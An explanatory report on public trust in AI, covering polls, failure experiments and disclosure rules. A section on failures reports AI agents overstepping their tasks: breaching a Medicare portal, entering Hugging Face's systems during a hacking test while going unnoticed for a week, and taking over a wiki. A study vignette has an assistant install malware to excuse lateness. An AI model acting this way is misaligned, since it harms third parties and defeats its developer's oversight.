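| Question | Under 30 | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Has some or a lot of trust in AI's information (NORC) | 55% | 50% |
| Has at least some trust in businesses' use of AI (Gallup) | 20% | 27% |
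| Thinks AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 47% | 39% |
| Expects AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 48% | 40% |

Gallup's figures show a sharp one-year fall in how much young people trust businesses with AI, but the fall gives no reason to think that they now believe ChatGPT's answers less.

Trust in AI's information was lowest among people aged 30 to 44, at 42%, compared with 55% among those aged 45 to 59 and 50% among those over 60. So it doesn't simply decline with age either. NORC suggests that people in their thirties and early forties have seen technology bubbles burst and are better informed about AI's limits. It didn't test this explanation, which would apply at least as well to people of 50. Each group had only a few hundred people, so another survey should confirm the dip before anyone tries to explain it.

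### Differences between countries

People in many emerging economies use and trust AI more than people in rich ones do. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used it regularly, and similar shares trusted it. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and 40% to 48% trusted it.

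The online sample probably exaggerates these differences. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. In its data on entire populations, AI use rises with national income, the reverse of the pattern among these employees. The differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but this adjustment cannot represent people who are not online.

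Expectations about work may explain part of the gap. In an international survey, more than 60% of people in India, Nigeria, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. In the US and Canada, about two thirds expected it to eliminate jobs. National attitudes also change. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, while nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points in a single year.

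Knowledge of AI might also affect trust, but the results depend on how researchers measure knowledge. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* links self-reported AI literacy with greater trust and use. Three quarters of people in emerging economies believed they could use AI effectively, compared with half in advanced ones. The Reuters Institute instead tested people in nine countries with true-or-false questions about AI. After its researchers controlled for awareness of AI products, people who scored higher trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. Trust may therefore increase when people feel competent and decrease when they know where a system fails.

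Across countries, trust in chatbots as a news source correlates strongly with using them for news, more strongly than trust in social media correlates with its use. The Reuters Institute thinks this is because people usually go to a chatbot for news on purpose, but come across news on social media while doing something else. If so, the correlation should weaken as AI answers become harder to avoid.

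### How use can rise without trust

AI use has grown fast. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024, the share of people using a chatbot or similar tool each week rose from 18% that year to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Pew found that 33% of Americans had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49% used one in 2026, although it changed its question between the two surveys. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of people in Britain use AI weekly, despite their worries about privacy and trust.

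**Who the users are.** The first people to take up chatbots were probably keener on them than those who followed. As a result, average trust can fall among users without anyone losing trust. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 start using AI, and that half of them already trust it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who trust AI | 24 of 30 (80%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Non-users who trust AI | 14 of 70 (20%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
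| Everyone who trusts AI | 38 of 100 (38%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Trust has dropped by 12 points among both users and non-users, even though nobody has changed their mind, because the makeup of the two groups has changed. A survey that reported only users would wrongly suggest that experience had made people sceptical.

NORC's figures allow a rough test of whether using AI makes people trust it. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while daily, weekly and occasional use all rose. If everyone who took up AI had become as trusting as NORC's existing users, the share of Americans who trusted AI's information would have risen from about 43% to 50% in those seven months. Quinnipiac found no such rise over a period that included those months. The new users may have remained more doubtful than existing users, or trust among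 existing users may have fallen enough to cancel out the gain. The comparison is loose, because NORC counted "some" trust and Quinnipiac asked whether people could trust AI most of the time.

People may use AI because it is quick, whether or not they think it is the best source. In the nine-country survey that Simon describes, convenience was a far more common reason for using AI than reliability, and 56% liked being able to interact with it in ordinary language. Most of those who asked it factual questions still trusted the answers, so their trust seems to be sufficient for their purposes but not their reason for using AI.

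Some AI use involves little choice. In the same survey, 57% of people had seen or engaged with an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. Many workers also encounter AI because their employer introduced it. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% of Americans between April and November 2025.

People can dislike an AI because they think it is accurate, since an accurate AI is better able to replace workers. In 2026, Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% the year before. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, and their trust in businesses fell in the same year.

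That coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. Young adults were still slightly less likely than the rest of the public to expect job losses, so worry about jobs cannot by itself explain why they are more likely to think AI harmful. Expectations of job losses also rose by nine points among people aged 45 to 59, but trust in businesses fell most among young adults. Concern about privacy may also contribute to unease, as 71% of Americans in Pew's survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

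### What the data can separate

Quinnipiac asked about trust in AI's information and expectations about its effects in the same two polls, with the same wording each time. The share of respondents expecting AI to do harm rose by 11 points, while trust in the information stayed level. A growing belief that AI gets things wrong is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people have become more pessimistic about it. Surveys also show that many people use AI without considering it the most reliable source available.

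The surveys can't show how much of the pessimism about AI comes from jobs, privacy or politics, because the published totals don't show whether the people who became worried about work were the same people who lost trust. The surveys also can't separate a change in users' opinions from a change in who the users are.

Some of the data needed to test whether using chatbots raises trust in AI may already exist. Pew, Gallup and Ipsos draw their US samples from standing panels, whose members agree to take surveys repeatedly. Some members have probably answered the same question about AI in more than one year, though the pollsters publish only the totals for each sample. By matching those answers, researchers could compare people who started using chatbots between two surveys with people who did not. If the new users already trusted AI more before they started, the high trust among users would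 partly reflect who chooses to use it. If their trust rose more than other people's after they started, experience would be the more likely explanation.

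## What happens to trust after a publicized failure?

A newspaper can tell millions of people about a wrong answer that few of them would have seen themselves. In experiments where people read about a mistake, they were quicker to expect mistakes from other algorithms after an algorithm erred than from other humans after a human erred. Yet American polls show no clear drop in trust in AI's answers after newspapers exposed errors in Google's health summaries in January 2026. The effect of misconduct by AI agents later that year is harder to judge, because few surveys were timed to measure it.

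### Wrong answers and misconduct

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that one of Google's AI Overviews had wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Another gave false information about liver function tests. According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the "vast majority" of its summaries were factual and helpful, and that they were about as accurate as its other search features. About a week after the first report, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google had removed some of the summaries.

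Other failures involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as running programs or visiting websites. By October 2026, OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved, including the breach of an Australian Medicare portal. In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, identified GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype among the models involved. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI did not notice for a week. Nolan (2026) reports that another group of agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it.

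These failures give people reason to doubt different things. A false statement about liver tests casts doubt on the accuracy of a system's answers. A break-in casts doubt on whether a system stays within its task and whether its developer can control it, but casts little doubt on its accuracy. OpenAI's silence about the wiki casts doubt on the company. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, makes a related distinction between a lack of trust and distrust, which it treats as an expectation of bad behaviour.

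### From one algorithm to the next

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in public services. In one, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

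The table shows this experiment and four other comparisons. Higher numbers, on a scale from 1 to 7, mean that people thought an error more likely.

| What participants read about | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| False accusations of fraud (202 technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate stated (502) | 5.44 | 4.77 |
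| Unemployment benefits, second experiment (403 in this row and the next) | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, with a note that the systems differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Longoni and colleagues call this greater generalization from algorithms "algorithmic transference". They explain it by people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are. In the experiment with 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing it at 4.46. Participants who did better on a 16-question test about AI generalized just as much.

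Participants in the last row read a note explaining that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. The note removed the difference between the results for algorithms and for people. In another experiment, human oversight also removed this difference. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm rated the risk of error at 5.39 for a second algorithm working alone and at 4.30 for one that only assisted a person.

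Every participant in these comparisons read about a failure, so some of the gap could come from an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. The effect of the note counts against this, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite the note. But without a group that read about no failure, the experiments can't show how much the news changed participants' trust.

The damage extended to the organisations that use algorithms. In one experiment, 200 people read that an algorithm or a person had failed in a Pennsylvania police department's work on child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police if the police used an algorithm or a person. Trust in the police averaged 2.52 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person. Expectations of another error accounted for 0.36 points of the gap, or about a quarter. Much of the rest may reflect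 unease about giving such work to an algorithm.

The way the press describes a failure may affect how far distrust spreads. Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about the same wrong benefit calculations, attributing them to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A headline about "AI" might therefore hurt Google's rivals more than a headline about "Google". This may not hold for AI Overviews, however, because participants who read about the brand mostly assumed that humans had made the decisions, whereas reports about AI Overviews named both the company and the technology.

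Generalizing from one AI system's failure to others is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so one system's fault is weak evidence about another. But many chatbot products run on the same LLM, and a fault in that model can appear in all of them. An error by one is therefore good evidence about the others, and weaker evidence about a product built on a rival's model. None of the failed systems in these experiments was a chatbot that answers questions, so whether people draw this distinction is untested.

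### When the AI misbehaves

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate misconduct and included a comparison group without a failure. They asked 720 US adults to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted everyone's work. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure.

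Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to do wrong, for example by breaking the law. The average rating for chatbots rose from 2.74 out of 7 after the ordinary story to 3.93 after the malicious one, and the rating for human assistants rose from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that people generalize more from a chatbot than from a human assistant.

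In a second experiment, 684 people answered questions about AIs in general and humans in general, and the assistant was named Ezal. Ezal's misconduct worsened opinions of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but did not worsen opinions of humans in general when Ezal was human. People evidently see AIs as a group and judge the rest by one member's behaviour. Errors that people experience themselves can have a similar effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

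The ratings in both of Manoli's experiments were about morality, so they don't show that people would believe a chatbot's answers less. The story also gave the assistant a selfish motive, while OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. Readers might blame the company more than the AI for that.

### Polls before and after

Several American surveys included the same question before and after one of these failures became news. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a poll taken two months after the reports about Google. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) gives results from a Reuters/Ipsos series that began in March 2026, including a poll published two weeks after Nolan's report on the German wiki.

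| Measure | Before | After | News in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University) | 22%, April 2025 | 21%, March 2026 | Google's health errors |
| Net trust (trust minus distrust) in Gemini (Laughlin) | About +17, April 2025 | About +23, April 2026 | Google's health errors |
| Average net trust in ten AI brands (Laughlin) | +12.1, October 2025 | +8.5, April 2026 | Google's health errors |
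| AI has a negative impact on society (International Business Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | The German wiki |

Trust in AI's information and trust in Gemini, Google's main AI brand, did not fall measurably after the health errors in AI Overviews. This makes a large and lasting effect unlikely, but a small or brief one could have gone undetected. Quinnipiac's polls were 11 months apart, long enough for trust to dip and recover. Many people may also not connect AI Overviews with Gemini, and the brand question was about doing the right thing, not about accuracy.

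Average trust in AI brands began falling after October 2025, before the Guardian published anything about health summaries. Laughlin links the decline to other bad news, including layoffs attributed to AI, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. If trust was already falling by 0.6 points a month, the average over those six months, it would drop by 1.8 points in the three months after any incident, even one that had no effect on trust.

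Politics is another possible cause. Democrats' average net trust in the ten brands fell from above 12 in October to 7.4 in April, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Dangerous advice about cancer should worry both parties, so a fall concentrated among Democrats probably has more to do with politics than with wrong answers, unless the two groups followed very different news.

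The three-point rise in negative views in September may be due to chance, since two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by four points without any change in public opinion. Even if the rise was real, the question was about AI's impact on society, so respondents could have been thinking of OpenAI's agents, jobs or something else in that month's news.

Trends within a single country can mislead in the same way. Australians' net trust in ChatGPT fell by 6.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest fall in any country Laughlin lists. If their trust fell further after the Medicare breach, part of that drop would probably have happened without the breach.

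Comparing polls with different wording can also make it look as if the public reacted to a failure when it didn't. This can happen if only the earlier poll offers a middle answer, which 37% of people chose in a Pew survey that Roser cites.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better chance of isolating the effect of a publicized failure. It asked its main questions in February to March and again in June to July, and the second round ended on July 19, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The two rounds show how opinion was moving before the disclosure, so a third could show whether that trend changed afterward.

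The other survey, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, ran from July 5 to August 1, so some people answered before the disclosure and others after it. Other events would have only a few weeks to affect a comparison of the two groups, though people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late. Detecting a five-point drop from 50% would take about 1,600 people in each group.

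### Apologies, explanations and fixes

A company can respond to a failure by disputing it, explaining it, apologising, promising to improve or fixing the fault. In most experiments on these responses, the robot or chatbot itself responds, so they are only indirect evidence of how a company's statement to the press affects trust.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that, in studies of robots, combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective responses to a failure, and that detailed explanations work better than a generic acknowledgement. When a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell further than when it had offered no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), also about robots, cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all restore less trust as failures accumulate. A developer that has to announce one incident after another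 may face the same problem.

It is less clear whether a system should accept the blame or place it elsewhere. The review *AI Apology* (2024) finds that systems usually recover more trust by accepting responsibility than by blaming something else, and that denial does worse than most other responses. But in some of the experiments it covers, human-like systems did better by blaming themselves and machine-like ones by blaming an outside cause. In a robot navigation experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), blaming outside factors worked best and admitting a problem of integrity worked worst. If that result applied to companies, one that admitted misconduct would regain less trust than one that blamed outside factors.

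Researchers have studied chatbot apologies less. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from an LLM and found that people broadly preferred the explanatory kind, though this depended on the mistake. Every version included an apology, and some participants found the replies too long, so a plain correction might have worked as well. Friendliness can also backfire after an error. In Sen and Lee's experiment, some participants came to see the chatbot's earlier small talk as manipulation.

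Google first disputed the Guardian's examples and then removed some of the summaries. Research on denial suggests that disputing the examples could have reduced trust in Google, but Gemini's ratings rose and show no sign of this. Public confidence in how AI companies respond to failures is already low, since only 13% of Americans in Laughlin's survey agreed that these companies respond quickly when their products cause harm.

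Regaining users' trust is not always good. An apology doesn't change a system's error rate, so a user who trusts the system more because of it may be trusting it too much again. Removing a false summary about liver tests makes the product safer only for people who would have seen that summary.

### How much should one failure change trust?

Suppose an AI system gives a billion answers a day. If 1% are wrong, it makes ten million errors a day, and a reporter who looks for an alarming one will find it. The reporter would also find one if 2% were wrong and the system made twenty million errors a day, so readers can learn almost nothing from the story about which rate is correct.

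Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. For someone deciding between the two rates:

new odds of a 2% rate = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rate is 2% ÷ chance of the evidence if it is 1%)

The table starts from even odds, meaning a 50% chance that the rate is 2%.

| Evidence | Ratio of chances | New chance that the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
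| A newspaper searches for an error and finds one | About 1 | About 50% |
| One answer picked at random is wrong | 2 | 67% |
| 20 of 1,000 answers picked at random are wrong | About 50 | 98% |

Neither Google's defence nor the examples it responded to show how often the health summaries are wrong. If 1% of all answers were wrong, the "vast majority" would be right but ten million a day would still be wrong, so Google and the Guardian could both be correct. Doctors would have to check a random sample of health summaries to establish the error rate.

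A single example can still justify a change in behaviour. Someone who had assumed that Google would not show unsafe advice to cancer patients learned that it could. This gives her reason to check medical summaries more carefully, because a mistake there can do serious harm, but not to doubt the summary of a film's plot. An error in the summary for a common search may also reach many more people than an error in one private conversation.

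A single case matters most when it reveals a kind of failure that people had thought unlikely. Suppose someone had thought there was a 5% chance that an AI under test could break into another company's systems. After the Hugging Face intrusion, their estimate should be close to 100%. They would learn much less from another wrong answer about health, because people already knew that AI systems make factual mistakes.

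Published cases show that a failure can happen, but their number is a poor guide to how often it does, because it also depends on how many tasks the agents performed, how closely the developer watched them and how much it chose to reveal. OpenAI's list of incidents could grow because its agents were behaving worse or because the company was monitoring them more closely. A rival with no published incidents might have safer agents or might not have noticed their failures.

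## What should developers and regulators tell the public?

To decide how far to rely on a chatbot, people need to know how often it is right about questions like theirs. Accuracy figures for each kind of question would come closest to providing this information, which people can't get from a general warning or a news story about one bad answer. Because the figures don't show which answers are wrong, developers should also make important answers quick to check.

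A published accuracy record and a notice that the user is talking to an AI both shape the user's general impression of a system. A flag on a doubtful answer changes how the user judges that answer, while links and pauses give the user a better chance to check the answer.

### A health chatbot

Suppose a health chatbot answers 1,000 questions, 900 about common conditions and 100 about rare ones. It is right 95% of the time about the common conditions and 70% of the time about the rare ones. Suppose also that checking an answer takes three minutes and exposes 80% of errors. The time it takes to catch one error is then:

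minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors that checking exposes)

| Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Time to check them all | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common | 95% | 45 | 45 hours | 75 minutes |
| 100 rare | 70% | 30 | 5 hours | 12.5 minutes |
| All 1,000 | 92.5% | 75 | 50 hours | 50 minutes |

If the developer published only the overall accuracy of 92.5%, people with rare conditions would expect that accuracy but get 70%. Separate figures for rare and common conditions would show users that checking an answer is six times as likely to reveal an error when the condition is rare.

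Users who checked only the answers about rare conditions would miss most of the errors, because 45 of the 75 are in answers about common conditions. The chatbot therefore should not present its answers about common conditions as verified. Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on how much harm an error could do. It may be worth spending 75 minutes to catch a wrong dose of a common painkiller, but not 12 minutes to catch a wrong date for the discovery of a rare disease.

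People also can't always tell which kind of question they are asking, since a headache is common but its cause may be rare. The chatbot would have to sort the questions itself, and it would make mistakes. If it flagged 80% of the rare questions and 5% of the common ones, it would flag 125 answers, of which about 26 would be wrong. A flagged answer would have about a one in five chance of being wrong, not three in ten. The developer should publish the error rate for the answers the chatbot flags.

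### Measuring and publishing accuracy

Accuracy on rare questions takes a lot of work to measure. If doctors marked a random sample of 1,000 real answers, only about 100 would concern rare conditions, and the estimate of 70% would have a margin of error of nine points. A margin of three points would take about 900 answers on rare conditions, compared with about 200 on common ones. Testers would need to seek out rare questions and repeat the work for each new model.

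A published accuracy rate helps people choose a sensible policy for relying on an AI. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, points out that relying on a far more accurate AI is still reasonable even when the AI turns out to be wrong in a particular case.

Many users already try to check some kinds of content more than others. In Pyae's survey, 68.0% said they always verify factual content, compared with 51.6% for numbers and 36.6% for creative ideas. Published accuracy figures could help users decide what to check, but only if the categories match the questions people ask. For example, a single accuracy figure of 92% for medicine would be little use to someone asking whether two drugs are safe together.

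### Feedback on past answers

Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one only when they saw the correct answers. A developer could provide some of this feedback later, much as a manufacturer recalls a faulty product. If doctors found that a chatbot had given wrong advice about a drug, the developer could notify everyone who had received that advice.

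Such a notice would reach the people most at risk, but it would give them a distorted picture of accuracy, because they would hear only about the errors. The developer could instead have experts check a random sample of the answers each user has received, and report the correct ones as well as the errors. That would cost much more, and the developer would have to keep people's health questions and show them to reviewers, which many users might refuse.

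### Answers that are easy to check

People are more likely to check an answer if checking is easier than working it out themselves. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

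Passi and colleagues give the example of an AI that determines whether there is a path through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the user has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws a line from the entrance to the exit, the user can check it at a glance. For a question about a drug dose, the equivalent would be a link to the exact sentence in the official leaflet, rather than to a 40-page document that the user would have to search.

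Relevant background facts can also help. In one experiment Passi and colleagues describe, people who saw them agreed with 47% of an AI's wrong answers, while people who did not agreed with 61%. But the facts also made people more confident in their own judgments, even when the facts were wrong. Links help only people who open them, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened one.

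### Pauses before acceptance

A designer can also make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the choices of 199 people who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

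Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click for it, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong:

| | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after a step or wait | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients | 3% | 9% | 18% |

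The extra steps reduced the harm from bad suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. When the choices of both ingredients were counted together, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant change.

Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with the extra steps and 56% without them. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was roughly 67% with the steps and 72% without them, so the steps probably also made people reject some good suggestions.

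Participants rated the designs with extra steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that a 30-second wait works on its own. People also tended to do worse on the AI's wrong suggestions when they trusted the system more or preferred to keep using it, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between such designs.

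Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed.

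Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People who answered it accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but they did not differ significantly from people who answered no question. The study therefore doesn't establish that either question is better than none.

Interruptions can also cancel out the convenience of using a chatbot. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones, and with no AI. One awkward version hid its answer again after 15 seconds, and another required prompts of at least 20 words.

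Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, and more than twice as long with the 20-word minimum. All six awkward versions took longer on average than writing without AI. Some participants got around the word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. However, people felt that the text was more their own, and with most versions they remembered it better. The study did not test whether they accepted fewer wrong answers.

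A pause takes less of users' time if it appears only where errors are likely. In the health example, a 10-second pause before every answer would add 2.8 hours of waiting per 1,000 questions, while pausing only before answers on rare conditions would add 17 minutes.

### Adapting to the user's trust

Another approach is to interrupt people only when they seem to trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports experiments in which laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

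Trust strongly affected whether the doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. This happened even though the AI showed a percentage confidence that matched its accuracy and the doctors received feedback after every case. Showing an accurate confidence figure, even with prompt feedback, may therefore not be enough to prevent these errors.

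Srinivasan and Thomason then varied what the AI showed according to the user's trust. When trust was 4 or below, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which cut underreliance by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why it might be wrong, which cut overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well. Forcing laypeople to pause for 10 seconds when their trust was high also reduced misplaced reliance. Showing the message "AI is thinking..." when trust was low did not help, and the message was false because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

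They also tried the explanations with a real LLM, a small version of Llama 3.1, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group:

| When trust was low or high | Same display for everyone | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These effects are large, but the groups were small and the results cover only moments when trust was low or high. The changes to the display could have affected people's later trust, so those moments may have involved different people or different questions in the two groups. The pauses made people wait 10 seconds, and the supporting explanations made them wait 15. The experiments measured accuracy and reliance, so they don't show whether people would put up with the interruptions for months.

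An ordinary chatbot would also have to guess how much its user trusts it. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of answers, the estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. High trust can also be justified. The simulated AI in their study was right only 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, most of the reasons for doubt would be reasons to reject correct answers.

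### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty has applied since August 2026. The duty covers chatbots, AI agents and avatars, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* notes that it applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, the Commission interprets the exception strictly in its guidelines, so providers of general-purpose chatbots should assume that they must disclose.

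People learn from the notice that they are dealing with AI, but not how often it is right. The notice may still make some people more careful, since readers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were better at spotting bad arguments when the arguments were labelled as AI. It will make little difference to someone who has deliberately opened ChatGPT.

The Act requires more information about high-risk systems, but mainly for organisations. The instructions for such a system must describe its limitations and level of accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. These instructions are written for the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, and the Article does not require anyone to give the hospital's patients an accuracy figure.

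The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this unusual duty. Awareness is a modest goal, because someone can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer.

Neither article applies yet. Under the amended timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The Act defines high-risk systems partly by their intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot may not be subject to these duties even if many people ask it about their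 medicines.

### Incident reports

California and New York have laws covering much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk such as AI help with a biological weapon.

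New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. False advice about liver tests would fall outside both laws unless it led to a catastrophe.

Officials are the main readers of these reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a summary each year from 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary could show the public that serious incidents happen, but not which company's chatbot is safer.

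### Developers' own guidelines

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, models should express uncertainty more explicitly when the stakes are high, but they should avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers. Since October 2025, the spec has also included an instruction to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

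Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson. It compares trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate only if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became unreliable.

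Both documents describe intended behaviour, so they are not evidence of what the models do. Developers could publish how often a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so outsiders could judge whether it follows the guidelines.

The people who most need to know an AI's accuracy are often not the ones who receive the information:

| Disclosure | Main readers | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
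| Notice under Article 50 | Everyone who uses the chatbot | The source is an AI |
| Instructions under Article 13 | Hospitals, employers and other deployers | The system's accuracy and limitations |
| Incident reports | State officials | A serious failure has happened |
| Model guidelines | Researchers, journalists and a few users | How the developer wants the model to behave |
| Accuracy figure beside an answer | The person who asked | How often answers of that kind are right |

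### Stronger warnings or easier access to help?

Critics of Google's health summaries wanted a prominent warning at the top. Others worry that such warnings deter people from using help that is usually right. Whether a warning does more good than harm depends largely on what people do instead. Suppose a health chatbot is right about 70% of questions on rare conditions. A warning helps someone who then asks a specialist who is right 90% of the time, but it harms someone who has no doctor and falls back on a guess that is right half the time.

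The two sides could agree on a warning that gives people a reason for caution and a next step, such as "This answer concerns a rare condition, and about three in ten such answers are wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you change your dose." But this wouldn't help someone who can't reach a pharmacist, and if it were repeated often enough, it could become as easy to ignore as a disclaimer.

### Trust and liability

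Companies gain when people trust their products, and also want to limit their liability when the products are wrong. A general disclaimer can serve both aims if it offers some legal protection and few users change their behaviour because of it. An accuracy table is riskier, since it could put off customers and give lawyers a written record of known weaknesses.

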